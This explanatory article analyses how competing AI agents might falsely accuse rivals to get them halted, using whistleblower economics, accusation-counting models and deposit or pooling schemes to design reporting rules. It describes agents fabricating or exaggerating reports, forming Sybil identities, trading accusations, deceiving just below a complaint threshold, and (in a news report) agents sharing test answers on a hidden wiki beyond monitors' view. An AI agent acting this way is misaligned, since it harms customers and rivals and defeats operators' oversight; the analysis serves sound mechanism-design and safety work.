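# False accusations by competing AI agents to get rivals halted

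## Reporting schemes that halt agents, and why a competitor might lie

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as buying goods online or making phone calls. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional programs, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded task. Most recent agents are language-model agents, in which a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

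A halting scheme is a set of rules under which an operator stops or removes an agent on evidence that it broke a rule. The evidence may come from the operator's own monitoring, from people, or from other agents. An agent that competes with the one it accuses gains from the halt whether or not its rival did anything wrong. Direct studies of false accusations among AI agents are recent, so much of the evidence about them comes from older settings in which one party can get another thrown out or shunned, such as online marketplaces, computer networks and competition between firms.

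### What halting an agent means

The mildest halt is a pause, in which the agent stops acting for minutes or hours, keeps its memory and unfinished tasks, and then resumes. A suspended agent loses access to its tools or its market until someone reviews the case, which may take days or weeks. Permanent removal means the operator deletes the agent or bars it for good.

A false accuser's gain also depends on how many instances of an agent the operator halts. The same model can serve many users at once, each through a separate instance with its own memory, tools and history. Chan and colleagues observe that instances can behave differently and so may deserve different treatment. Halting one instance takes an assistant away from one user, while halting every instance of a product could force a company out of a market.

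Some measures can have the effect of a halt without switching an agent off. Chan and colleagues propose certificates of an agent's properties that the issuer can revoke. Other agents could then receive a warning not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. If no customer's agent will deal with a selling agent, it is effectively suspended from trade. Chan and colleagues also discuss rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions after a mistake. A rollback can cancel a bad purchase, but it cannot recover the customers an agent lost during a false halt, meaning the halting of an agent that had kept the rules.

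### Why designers turn to other agents for reports

The obvious alternative is a central monitor, a team or program that watches every agent, but such monitors miss things. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test, and that volunteers then kept finding more gathering places. The public learned of the board from a news agency, although any agent that read it had seen the evidence.

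Another reason to have agents report each other is that it requires less extra reading than monitoring everything. A monitor that watches everything has to read roughly as much as all the agents together write, and most of that is harmless. An agent that negotiates with another agent already reads the other's messages. It may also see what no single operator can, because a company has its own agents' logs but usually not those of the companies it deals with. Chan and colleagues accordingly list agents that interact with other agents among the parties who should be able to report incidents.

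A peer agent is still not a reliable witness, because it sees only part of the other agent's conduct. If the two compete, it also has a stake in how that conduct looks.

### From observation to halt

Suppose that four shopping agents, A, B, C and D, work on one online marketplace. Each recommends headphones to customers and earns a commission on what they buy. The marketplace forbids deceptive claims and halts agents that make them. A now reports that B told customers a pair of headphones was waterproof when it was not. (Researchers at Berkeley have simulated competing agents that can report each other, with results that belong to a later section.)

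If 1,000 customers a day were divided evenly among agents A, B, C and D, each would serve 250. If A's report got B halted and B's customers spread evenly over the other three, each of those would serve about 333. B would lose all 250 of its daily customers, while A, C and D would each gain about 83, even though C and D reported nothing.

The process that leads to B's removal has five steps: observation, report, check, decision and halt. Deception can begin at the observation step. A may read B's public listings or pose as a customer, and a false customer can press B with leading questions until its language model generates a claim that the headphones would survive a swim. The transcript is then genuine, but B might never have made that claim to a real customer.

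A report here means a statement by one agent (the accuser) that another (the target) broke a rule. The report itself is the easiest place to lie. A language model can fabricate a convincing record of a conversation in seconds. It can also quote a real conversation accurately but leave out the sentence in which B warned that the headphones tolerate only light rain.

A verifier, which may be a person, program or model, then checks the report before anyone acts on it. If the marketplace keeps its own record of conversations, the verifier can spot a forged transcript at once. If the verifier has only A's word against B's, it must judge which account is more plausible, and A wrote its account to convince the verifier. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a vendor's list of failures by AI agents, uses a stricter check. It asks anyone who submits an incident for a source that its staff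 or software can fetch and a sentence in that source that confirms what happened. The registry quarantines whatever it cannot verify and leaves it out of the count. This suits a registry, where an entry can wait without hurting anyone. But if a marketplace quarantines A's report and B really is deceiving people, B can keep selling to them in the meantime.

The decision applies a rule to the checked report. The rule sets how strong the evidence must be, how serious the breach must be, and what follows. An agent can exploit a rule that counts accusers. If the marketplace acts once three agents complain, A can open two more accounts and complain from all three. Accounts that one party controls but presents as independent are called Sybil identities. Chan and colleagues point out that anonymity makes this possible, and they propose linking each agent to a legally responsible person or company,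 whose name need not be public. Identity checks would not solve the whole problem, because real competitors with real accounts, such as C and D, gain as much as A does from B's removal. Their complaints therefore support A's accusation less than complaints from agents with nothing to gain would.

A benefits from the lie once B is halted, but how much depends on whether the halt comes before or after the check. A cautious designer may want to halt first, since a dangerous agent can do a great deal of damage while a verifier reads logs. A then profits even if the verifier rejects the report. If the check takes two days, A gains about 167 customers before the verifier clears B, and more if the report arrives just before a big sale.

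### Fabrication, exaggeration, mistake and selfish truth

A's accusation could have come about in four ways, and they call for different responses.

A may have fabricated the accusation. In that case, B described the headphones correctly, and A invented the word "waterproof". We can call this a lie without a theory of machine minds if A's own records contradict what A wrote.

A may have exaggerated, presenting a small or doubtful breach as one serious enough for a halt. B wrote "fine in any weather", which is a loose claim, and A reported systematic fraud. Exaggeration is harder to catch than fabrication because the verifier looks for a questionable sentence and finds one. Confirming that the sentence exists is a factual check, but to reject the report the verifier must also judge how serious the breach was.

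A may have made an honest mistake. It may have checked B's claim against the specifications of last year's model, which was not waterproof, although this year's is. A false report is any report of a violation that did not happen, whether mistaken or fabricated. B loses its customers either way, but the difference matters when the marketplace decides what to do about A. Penalizing every rejected report deters liars, but it also punishes agents that misread a specification and may discourage careful agents from reporting.

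A may also send a true accusation purely to get B's customers. A's motive has no bearing on whether B deceived people, which is what the marketplace needs to find out. The report protects customers who would have taken the headphones swimming, whatever A's reason for sending it. A's self-interest even helps, because it gives A a reason to study B's listings closely that no neutral party has. The marketplace gets this scrutiny without paying the bounties that some schemes would offer for reports that prove correct. A scheme that rejected every self-interested report would lose most of what competitors know about each other.

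A competitor's motive for reporting a rival justifies checking the report carefully, but not discarding it. Even when every report is true, self-interest skews which agents get reported. Agent A will report deception by agent B, whose customers it can win, but may overlook the same deception by an agent that sends it business or works in a different market. A regulator who used the number of reports to identify the worst offenders would instead identify the agents with the most attentive rivals.

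Bad-mouthing, an older term from the study of online ratings, describes a related abuse in which someone gives a party unfairly negative ratings or reports in order to damage it. Agent A bad-mouths agent B if it posts a string of one-star reviews of B, or accuses B of deceptions that never took place.

Ballot-stuffing means giving a party unfairly positive ratings, often through allies or invented identities. A does this if it opens fifty customer accounts and uses each to praise its own advice.

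Ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing can work together. If the marketplace gives more weight to reports from well-rated agents, A can inflate its own rating first, so that its false reports about B count for more. A single unfair report can also remove B from the market if it leads to a halt, whereas one unfair review among hundreds would barely change B's average rating.

### The agent hotlines of September 2026

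Agents can now report other agents, though the best-known reporting channels don't halt the agents reported. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* reported on 16 September 2026 that two new hotlines had appeared after a series of incidents. One is the AI Contact Hotline, created by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. The other is agenthotline.ai, also called the AI Agent Hotline. Its operators are less prominent; Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* credits both sites to security researchers.

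The AI Contact Hotline can take messages from agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with little access to the network. Many such agents can still load a web page by sending a request that contains its address. An agent can write its report into that address, as Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* explains, and the hotline's server receives the report with the request. The other hotline is designed for agents with freer network access and takes reports through a single typed command. It also offers developers ready-made prompts for their own agents. According to Heute, these tell an agent to report at once any credible sign of unauthorised access, a security breach or misused login details; the list doesn't include misleading claims about headphones.

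The word "credible" requires the reporting agent to judge its own evidence first. Multiplayer.it recommends that people verify every report before relying on it, because agents make mistakes and someone could manipulate what they send. It describes the hotlines as a way to inform people about possible anomalies. Redwood Research cannot halt agents on other companies' servers, so a report has no effect until a reader investigates, warns the operator or publishes. That removes most of the reward for a false accusation, at least until some operator starts halting agents solely because of a hotline's warning. Heute counts three calls so far, too few to show how often agents report falsely. Two concerned an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and the third is not yet public.

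It is also hard to know who sent a report. In an online profile, Greenblatt gives the hotline's address for AIs and asks people not to use it, but an ordinary web request carries no proof that an agent sent it, let alone which agent. Greenblatt also lists cryptographic keys there and warns readers not to trust them if they differ from the copies elsewhere. These keys help senders confirm that they are reaching Greenblatt, but they don't verify who the sender is.

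Some agents have reported security concerns without a hotline. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published two emails from agents and called them "vaguely coherent". One sender introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, with $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. The email shows an agent with money to earn writing to an outsider about security, though it isn't evidence of false accusation. A more conventional proposal has companies, rather than agents, do the reporting. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a framework from a coalition of more than 120 organisations that would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps involving agents and keep detailed records of them.

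False reports can disrupt even a reporting channel that doesn't halt agents. The French article *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* warns that a malicious or faulty AI could flood a hotline with false reports to paralyse legitimate systems or mislead the researchers who read them. It also repeats a joke circulating at the time, that the hotlines will need more AIs to sort the complaints.

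The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had faced a similar flood of reports, sent by people, more than a year earlier. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the maintainer said that worthless AI-written security reports were so numerous that they amounted to an attack on the project, and announced an instant ban for anyone who sent one. AI models have improved a lot since, but someone still has to read a report to find out that it is worthless. The senders presumably wanted credit or a reward and had no competitor to ruin. The maintainer would have liked to charge them for the wasted time, which is close to requiring a deposit, a sum or privilege that the accuser loses if the verifier rejects the report.

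## Economic theory of when a false accusation pays

Economists treat an accusation as a gamble. The accuser gives up something to make it, gains something if the verifier believes it, and may lose something if the verifier doesn't. Modeling these gains and losses shows which features of a halting scheme make lying worthwhile and how large a penalty would be needed to stop it.

### What a halted rival is worth

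Suppose that n agents compete for a prize worth V in each period, say a day's commissions, and divide it equally. Each earns V/n. If the operator halts one of them and the others divide its share, each survivor earns V/(n − 1), so its gain per period is

V/(n − 1) − V/n = V/(n(n − 1)).

Let G be that gain summed over the periods that remain. An agent thinking of a false report also has to consider q, the chance that the verifier accepts it; c, the cost of filing it; and F, the penalty if the verifier rejects it. The agent pays c in either case, wins G with probability q and loses F with probability 1 − q. Lying therefore pays when

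qG > c + (1 − q)F.

Suppose the four shopping agents from the earlier example split $120 a day equally, so each earns $30. If A gets B halted, A, C and D each earn $40, a gain of $10 a day. With five days left, A's total gain, G, is $50. If the verifier accepts one false report in ten and filing costs $1, A's expected gain is $5 and its expected cost is $1 + 0.9F, where F is the penalty for a rejected report. The false accusation therefore pays if F is less than about $4.40.

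That penalty is less than half of what A would gain in a single day, and it is enough only because this verifier rejects most false reports. If the verifier accepted half of them, the penalty would have to exceed $48. If it accepted one in fifty, A's expected winnings would equal the filing cost, so the operator would need no penalty.

Halting B before checking the report makes a false accusation more profitable for A. If B sits idle for a day while the verifier reads logs, A earns an extra $10 even when the verifier rejects the report. The penalty has to rise by the same $10, to about $14.40, before lying stops paying.

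This analysis assumes that q is fixed and that A knows it. But a language-model agent can change q by choosing the accusation that is hardest to check or by rewriting the report to make it more persuasive. An operator who measured q on last month's false reports may therefore be setting the penalty too low.

### Crowded markets

Each survivor's gain from a halt shrinks roughly with the square of the number of competitors, because the halted agent had a smaller share to lose and more survivors divide it. When eight agents split the same $120 a day, a halt brings each survivor about $2.14 more a day, or $10.70 over five days, compared with $50 when there are four agents. With ten agents the five-day gain is $6.70, and a one-in-ten chance of that doesn't cover the $1 filing cost.

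In the market of four, C and D gain as much as A without paying to file or risking the penalty, so each would rather A made the false accusation. In a market of two, A would keep the whole gain of $60 a day, or $300 in all, and only a penalty above about $32 would make the lie unprofitable.

A successful liar also has more reason to lie again. Once B is halted, halting a second rival is worth $20 a day to A, and halting the last one is worth $60.

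The gain shrinks with roughly the square of the number of agents only if the prize is fixed. If every new agent brought its own $30 of business, the gain would be 30/(n − 1), which falls much more slowly. AI agents also may not make this calculation. In simulations described in a later section, false reporting did not vary with the number of agents.

### The honest witnesses that a penalty silences

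Penalties apply to rejected reports, and verifiers reject some true ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of true reports, and agent E, which books flights and has no stake in headphone sales, sees B deceive a customer. The operator pays a bounty of $2 for a report that proves correct. E reports if 0.8 × 2 is more than 1 + 0.2F, so the penalty, F, must be below $3. A stops filing false reports only when the penalty reaches $4.40. An operator who raises the penalty gradually therefore loses E's true reports before it stops A's false ones.

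An 80% chance of $50 is worth $40, so A would keep reporting real deceptions by B until the penalty reached $195. With a penalty between $4.40 and $195, the scheme would receive true reports from rivals but none from bystanders, so violations by an agent without close rivals would go unreported.

A slightly larger bounty of $2.50 helps, but it leaves the operator a range of only about thirty cents in which to set the penalty. E keeps reporting at penalties up to $5. The bounty also rewards A's lies when they succeed, which raises the penalty needed to stop them to about $4.70.

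Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, worked out this balance between reward and sanction for employees who report their firms. In their model a firm decides whether to break the law, and an employee sees what it did and decides whether to file a claim. A court then convicts an innocent firm with probability αp and acquits a guilty one with probability αn, both below one half. The employee receives a reward R if the court convicts and pays a sanction f if it acquits. A false claim pays when

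αp/(1 − αp) > f/R,

and a true claim pays when

(1 − αn)/αn > f/R.

The left-hand sides are the odds of winning with a false claim and with a true one. If f/R lies between these odds, employees report guilty firms and leave innocent ones alone. With the headphone market's error rates of 10% and 20%, the sanction must be at least a ninth of the reward and less than four times the reward. Buccirossi and colleagues then add retaliation, a cost the employee bears whether or not the claim succeeds. Their condition for a false claim becomes the accuser's condition above, with retaliation replacing the filing cost.

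They also give the rule of thumb that a reward equal to the sanction plus twice the cost of retaliation induces the right behaviour for any court that is right more often than wrong. For agent A, this rule gives a penalty of $48, the same as the penalty needed when the verifier decides by coin flip. With that penalty, E would need a bounty of more than $13 to speak up. Every whistleblower in the model stands to earn the same reward, so the model has no bystanders like E and can't account for the loss of their reports.

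Only one of the remedies Buccirossi and colleagues consider, a more accurate court, helps in every case. A stricter standard of proof makes both false and true claims less likely to succeed, and it may shift a scheme directly from employees reporting everybody to employees reporting nobody. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that countries with weak courts should not pay rewards for reporting.

A legislator can set the whistleblower's reward, R, but a marketplace cannot set what agent A gains from halting its rival B, because A's reward is B's business. Penalties are also harder to apply to AI agents. Buccirossi and colleagues recommend criminal penalties because a whistleblower may be too poor to pay a fine that matches a large reward. An AI agent cannot go to prison and may own nothing, so the penalty has to fall on the company behind it or come out of a deposit.

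Threatening a false accusation can also pay, even if no one files it. In a model by Buccirossi and colleagues, the employee can first approach the firm and ask for a bribe, and for a range of rewards, employees blackmail only innocent firms. In the headphone market with no penalty, A expects to make $4 by falsely accusing B. The accusation would give B a one-in-ten chance of losing $150 over five days, so avoiding it is worth $15 to B. Any payment between $4 and $15 leaves both better off than a report would, although B has done nothing wrong. A penalty above $4.40 would make A lose money by reporting, and if B knows this, the threat no longer works.

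### How false reports weaken deterrence

Halting an agent on a false accusation harms that agent and also weakens every other agent's incentive to follow the rules, because an agent that may be halted even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

Suppose the operator halts every agent that anyone reports, that a halt costs an agent $100, and that breaking the rules earns it an extra $40. Rivals report 60% of violators and 5% of compliant agents. A violator then expects to lose $60 to halts, and a compliant agent expects to lose $5. Breaking the rules adds $55 to the expected loss but earns only $40, so the agent complies.

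If false reports increase until rivals report 30% of compliant agents, an agent that cheats still expects to lose $60, but a compliant agent now expects to lose $30. Cheating adds only $30 to the expected loss and still brings in $40, so the agent cheats, even though the chance of catching a violator hasn't changed. Deterrence depends on the gap between the chance that a violator is caught and the chance that a compliant agent is falsely reported. That gap is 55 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second.

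Buccirossi and colleagues derive the same gap for firms. If employees report only guilty firms, a firm breaks the law when the profit from doing so exceeds its sanction multiplied by 1 − αn. If employees report all firms, guilty or innocent, the multiplier falls to 1 − αn − αp, and some firms that would have obeyed the law break it.

The same percentages determine how far a verifier should trust a report before checking it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 agents (5%) are violators and rivals report 60% of them, which makes 300 true reports. If rivals also report 5% of the 9,500 compliant agents, they make 475 false reports, and about 39% of all reports are true. If they report 30% of compliant agents, they make 2,850 false reports, and only about 10% of all reports are true. The verifier then has about four times as many reports to read and finds the same 300 violators. Most reports would be true only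 if rivals reported fewer than about 3.2% of compliant agents.

However, the share of correct reports can also rise because deterrence has failed and more agents are cheating. If half of all agents cheated, and rivals still reported 60% of violators and 30% of the rest, two-thirds of reports would be correct.

Governments can offer bounties to find more violators. Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, asks how large the reward should be and when the government should employ police instead. In the model, whistleblowers bear a personal cost, and a reward may encourage false reports. Givati finds that rewards work better than police when the risk of a false report is small. As that risk grows, the best reward rises over some ranges and falls over others. *Of snitches and riches* (2018), on the rewards that US tax and securities authorities pay, likewise argues that a greater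 likelihood of successful false reports may call for a larger reward.

The deterrence gap suggests how this could happen. If false reports raise the risk for compliant agents from 5% to 30%, the operator can restore the original 55-point gap by catching 85% of violators instead of 60%. A larger bounty may attract the witnesses needed to do that, but it will also attract more liars, and past some point a smaller bounty works better.

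Buccirossi and colleagues describe their model as complementary to Givati's, which leaves out the possibility that a court exposes and punishes a false report. A government that can punish false reports can offer large rewards and rely on punishment to deter liars, whereas one that can't must set a reward that attracts witnesses without encouraging lies. An operator whose agents compete is closer to Givati's case whenever it can't collect a penalty. It is also worse off in one respect, because it doesn't set the largest reward for an accusation, which is the gain from having a rival halted.

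### One accuser and no evidence

So far q has been a property of the verifier. When a report comes without logs or a transcript, the verifier has to judge its credibility by considering who would make such a report, which in turn depends on how the verifier treats reports. Economists have studied this circularity mainly with workplace abuse and sexual assault in mind, where it is often one person's word against another's.

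*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) begins with one potential offender and one witness. The witness wants offenders punished but also has a private grudge or affection, unrelated to the offence and drawn from a bell curve. A witness whose accusation fails faces retaliation or stigma. As the punishment for the offender becomes very large, offences nearly vanish, and a witness who saw one becomes many times as likely to accuse as a witness who saw nothing. An accused person is still only as likely to be guilty as the standard of proof requires, because offences become rarer as an accusation becomes stronger evidence.

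Accusations become stronger evidence as they become rarer, because the strength of witnesses' grudges follows a bell curve. In equilibrium the judge seldom convicts, so accusing is rarely worth the risk and only a witness with a strong motive does it. A witness who saw an offence has an additional motive and needs less of a grudge. If true witnesses accuse when their grudge is more than one standard deviation above average, and false witnesses when it is more than two, then 16% of true witnesses and 2.3% of false ones accuse, a ratio of 7 to 1. If the cutoffs rise to three and four standard deviations, far fewer witnesses of either kind accuse, but the ratio rises to about 43 to 1.

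This depends on strong grudges being rare, but they are normal among competing agents. Every rival of B gains $50 from B's halt, so making accusation less profitable deters all potential liars or none, rather than all but a few. The result also requires a failed accusation to have some cost. If that cost is zero, increasing the punishment doesn't change the cutoffs.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) centres on retaliation. A principal wants to use one monitor's messages to decide when to act against a misbehaving agent, and the agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if the principal acts. If the principal acts exactly when the monitor complains, the agent learns from the intervention that the monitor complained, and can target its threats precisely. A principal that responds too readily to messages therefore stops receiving them.

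The principal does better to make intervention depend less on complaints. Suppose it intervenes with probability 0.6 after a complaint and 0.2 without one. A complaint then raises the monitor's risk of retaliation by 40 percentage points, instead of the 100 it would be if the principal intervened after every complaint and never otherwise. The agent also can't tell from an intervention whether anyone complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel worry that monitors will withhold true reports, but a market of rivals is more likely to suffer from false ones. Their remedy also does little harm if intervening only means reading an agent's logs, but much more if it means halting the agent, because halts without a complaint also hit compliant agents and so narrow the gap in expected punishment that deters misconduct.

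### Counting accusers

If one accuser is not enough, a natural rule is to wait for a second. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, ask why two unsupported accusations should convince anyone, since liars also know that two are needed. Their model deliberately gives true victims and false accusers the same payoffs. Each gains 1 from an arrest and loses a random amount between 0 and 1 by accusing. They differ only in how likely they think it is that someone else has a reason to accuse the same person. A victim thinks it fairly likely that the offender has harmed or will harm someone else, because such offenders tend to repeat. A false accuser, whose target is innocent, thinks it less likely that another person with a grudge will turn up.

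When an arrest requires two reports, each accuser has a reason to wait for someone else to report first. But an early report encourages any other accuser to come forward, and Lee and Suen show that this motive outweighs the reason to wait. The encouragement is worth more to someone who believes that another accuser exists, so victims report promptly more often than liars do.

In one example, a victim appears in a given period with probability 0.2 if the accused is guilty, and a would-be false accuser appears with the same probability if the accused is innocent. The victim puts the chance of a second victim at 60%, and the false accuser puts the chance of a second false accuser at 20%. Victims then report immediately 41% of the time, and false accusers 17% of the time. Two immediate reports are 7.24 times as likely against a guilty person as against an innocent one, compared with 3 times if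 everyone always reported immediately. If the second report comes from someone who waited to see whether another person would report, the ratio is 5.14. For a lone immediate report, it is 1.88.

In a population with 5% violators, those figures imply that a lone report would raise the probability of guilt from 5% to only 9%, and two prompt reports would raise it to about 28%.

Acting on a single report does worse. Nobody then needs encouragement to report, so the only motive left is to wait for someone else to do it. That motive is stronger for victims, because they expect that others might report, so they report promptly less often than liars do. If victims and false accusers are equally common, a prompt report under this rule slightly lowers the probability that the accused is guilty.

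Sealing reports can backfire for a related reason. Callisto, a reporting system that eight US universities had adopted by 2017, keeps an allegation private until someone else names the same person, so no victim has to go first. But Lee and Suen calculate that two sealed reports are less credible than two made openly. In an American Economic Association summary, Lee explains that sealing an allegation removes the temptation to wait, but also the encouragement that an open report gives others to come forward.

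Their extension with strategic targets describes how the fear of a false accusation can also do harm. An innocent person can avoid giving anyone a grievance, as when a professor passes a student whose work deserved to fail. Agent B might similarly stop undercutting the rival most likely to report it, and headphone buyers would pay more even if no one ever accused B.

Pei and Strulovici are much more pessimistic about adding up accusations, though they start from an argument in its favour. If a defendant is 80% likely to have committed each of two independent offences and the standard of proof is 90%, neither charge meets the standard on its own, even though the defendant is 96% likely to have committed at least one of the offences. A defendant who faces a single charge and is 91% likely to be guilty would be convicted. Some legal scholars therefore propose convicting whenever the probability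 of at least one unspecified offence is high enough, and firms often reason this way when they dismiss an employee who faces several complaints.

The argument takes the offences and the evidence as given, whereas in Pei and Strulovici's model the offender chooses how many offences to commit, each in front of a different witness, and the witnesses choose whether to speak. If the punishment is severe, the judge convicts only when both witnesses accuse, so the offender commits at most one offence. A witness who saw it can infer that the other saw nothing, so it expects to accuse alone and face retaliation, and tends to keep quiet. A witness who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other saw an offence, which gives it more reason to accuse if it bears a grudge. As a result, true and false accusations become almost indistinguishable.

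As the punishment grows, the probability of an offence approaches the standard of proof, so under a 90% standard, potential offenders offend about 90% of the time. This assumes that everyone would profit from an offence. If only 30% would, nearly all of that 30% offend. Adding witnesses makes the problem worse. Each witness becomes more willing to accuse, false accusations increase, and the reports together give the judge less information. This result still holds when accusers are penalised if later evidence exposes them.

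Two changes help in the model. First, the judge can consider each alleged offence separately, which makes the chance of conviction proportional to the number of accusations and removes the advantage of stopping at one offence. Reports then become informative and offences rare. Alternatively, a moderate punishment can let a single accusation carry weight. Fewer potential offenders then offend, though those who do tend to offend repeatedly. For a halting scheme, this second change favours a short suspension over permanent removal when the only evidence is other agents' word.

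The two papers disagree because they make opposite assumptions about who expects others to accuse the same offender. In Lee and Suen's model, real victims do, because offenders repeat their offences out of habit. In Pei and Strulovici's, false accusers do, because offenders limit their offences to stay below the number of accusations that triggers punishment. AI agents could behave in either way. A shopping agent whose product description wrongly lists headphones as waterproof will repeat the error to every customer, so its victims can expect others to complain. If a developer trains an agent under a rule that halts it after three complaints, the agent may learn to stop after deceiving two customers.

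Both models assume that false accusers have independent motives, but competitors often share one. C and D gain from B's halt just as A does, so A can expect them to be willing to accuse B too. Lee and Suen have a version in which the guilty and the innocent both face false accusers, and victims still expect more corroboration than liars do. But that difference can't exceed the chance that a potential accuser is a victim rather than a liar. If there is a 90% chance that a rival is ready to lie, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, and a second accusation from a rival adds little evidence to the first.

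How many accusers to require depends on how common liars are. In a later version of *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2021) look for the rule that minimises the expected number of offences while keeping the share of wrongful convictions under a ceiling. The best rule is always either to convict only if both witnesses accuse, or to let each accusation add equally to the chance of conviction. The additive rule is better when few people have a reason to lie and the ceiling on wrongful convictions is high. Otherwise, it is better to require both accusations.

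Requiring both reports to convict is the better rule for a market full of rivals, but it still deters poorly. If at most 10% of convictions may be wrongful, an average of about 0.9 offences are still committed out of two opportunities. The reports carry so little information that nine in ten convictions can be correct only if most defendants were guilty to begin with.

An operator could avoid this by promising to halt any agent on a single report, whether or not it believes the report. Pei and Strulovici (2020) consider such a promise by a judge. If the punishment is large enough, nobody offends, so everyone the judge convicts is innocent. The judge must still convict them, because the promise deters offenses only as long as the judge keeps it.

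## Rules designed to make false accusation unprofitable

An operator who can't make the verifier more accurate can still make false reports less profitable. The operator can arrange the competition so that an accuser gains nothing from a halt, take a deposit that the accuser loses if the report fails, or pay for reports according to how well they agree with other reports or with later audits. Each approach has a proof that honest reporting is more profitable than false reporting, but the proofs rest on assumptions that may not hold in a market of AI agents.

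### Separating accusers from the gain

Theorists have studied a similar problem in groups that choose a winner from among their own members, such as scientists awarding a prize. A member who wants the prize has a reason not to vote for the strongest rival. A selection rule is impartial if no member's vote can affect their own chance of winning. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, point out that ordinary plurality voting is not impartial. Even when members can't vote for themselves, a member's vote can decide whether a rival beats them.

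*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) gives an impartial rule that divides the members into two pools at random, ignores votes within a pool, and picks the members of each pool who got the most votes from the other. In one of the paper's examples, with six members and two places, the rule picks a pair with four votes in total, while the most popular pair had five.

An operator can use the same idea for accusations. Suppose a marketplace has six shopping agents that split $180 a day equally, and it randomly puts A, B and C in one pool and X, Y and Z in the other. It sends half of its customers to each pool, keeps them there, and ignores any report about an agent in the reporter's own pool. If it halts B, A and C each earn an extra $15 a day, but their reports about B don't count. X can report B but gains nothing, because B's customers never reach X's pool. In the payoff condition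 from the previous section, G is zero for every report that counts, so even a one-cent filing fee makes lying unprofitable.

This works only because the operator keeps the customers in their pool. A rule that halts any agent with two reports against it is impartial in the theorists' sense, because A's report can't affect whether the operator halts A, but A still profits when B is halted. The theory assumes that members care only about whether they win. A marketplace that assigns customers to agents can make that assumption roughly true. On the open web, where customers choose for themselves, B's customers may go to A.

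Ignoring reports within a pool also discards evidence. If six agents are split randomly into two pools of three and only one saw B deceive a customer, there is a 40% chance that the witness lands in B's pool and the operator ignores its report. Alon and colleagues prove that when random pools are used to choose a single winner, the winner has on average at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular member. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, found a random rule that raises this to half, which is the most any impartial rule can guarantee. These figures concern votes of support, so they don't translate directly into error rates for accusations.

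Holzman and Moulin found a way to count some votes within a pool. They divide members into districts, and anyone with a majority of their own district's votes becomes a local winner. If there are several local winners, everyone else's votes decide between them. Voting against a neighbour can't give the voter a majority, so these votes are safe to count. The rule needs a default winner for cases in which no district produces a majority. Holzman and Moulin prove that under any impartial rule where everyone has a chance of winning and extra support never hurts, the prize must sometimes go to someone nobody nominated.

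The use of a majority suggests handling accusations by judging each agent against a fixed standard instead of ranking agents by complaints. If a marketplace suspended its most-reported agent every month, A would have a second reason to accuse B, which is to avoid being the most-reported agent itself.

A more serious weakness is that direct rivals often hold the evidence. If the pools follow existing markets, with headphone sellers in one and flight bookers in the other, the operator doesn't need to control where customers go, but the flight bookers have probably never read a headphone listing. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) measures a similar problem in academic peer review, where authors competing for places at a conference also review each other's papers. The data were scores for how well each reviewer's expertise fitted each paper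 at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Keeping reviewers away from papers in their own pool reduced the total fit by 16.8% of the best achievable when the pools were random, and by 11.7% when an algorithm chose them to preserve good matches. In the worst case, with three reviews per paper, using two pools can lose three-sevenths of the fit.

The conference figures probably understate the loss for AI agents. A conference sends each reviewer the paper, so a reviewer from another pool needs only the expertise to judge it. Agent X would also need to see B's conversations with customers, and it can't report anything unless the operator supplies them.

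Agents in different pools can also trade accusations. A asks X to accuse B, and in return A accuses Y, one of X's rivals. Over five days, each halt is worth $75 to the agent that arranged it. Without pools, the halt would be worth only $30 to A because B's customers would spread over five survivors. If the verifier accepts one false report in ten and filing costs $1, a solo lie without pools pays if the penalty is below about $2.20. The trade pays if the penalty is below about $7.20, so the pools make collusion more profitable than the solo lies they were meant to prevent.

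The trade requires trust. Once X has accused B, A can avoid the fee and the risk by not accusing Y, so strangers who meet only once should find the bargain hard to keep. Agents that deal with each other every day could punish cheating, and a company that owned both A and X would need no bargain. Alon and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a rule for choosing two members out of six must withstand joint lies by any pair, it can't guarantee that the chosen pair has more than 40% of the most popular pair's votes, while choosing two at random guarantees 33%.

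Some computer networks use a more drastic rule to keep accusers from profiting. They expel the accuser along with the accused, as a later section describes.

### Charging for reports that fail

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a deposit scheme for embodied agents (AI systems that control robots, drones or vehicles). The scheme targets collusion, such as a robot car obstructing one robot arm so that another can collect all the blocks.

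Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. An agent can report others anonymously using a ring signature, which proves that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. It must also lock up a reporting deposit equal to the honesty deposit. The system's manager puts up a reward equal to the honesty deposits of all the agents named in the report, then watches whether they behave as the report predicted. If they do, they lose their deposits, and the accuser collects the reward and gets its reporting deposit back. Otherwise, the accuser forfeits the reporting deposit. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, holds the money so that nobody can withhold a payment.

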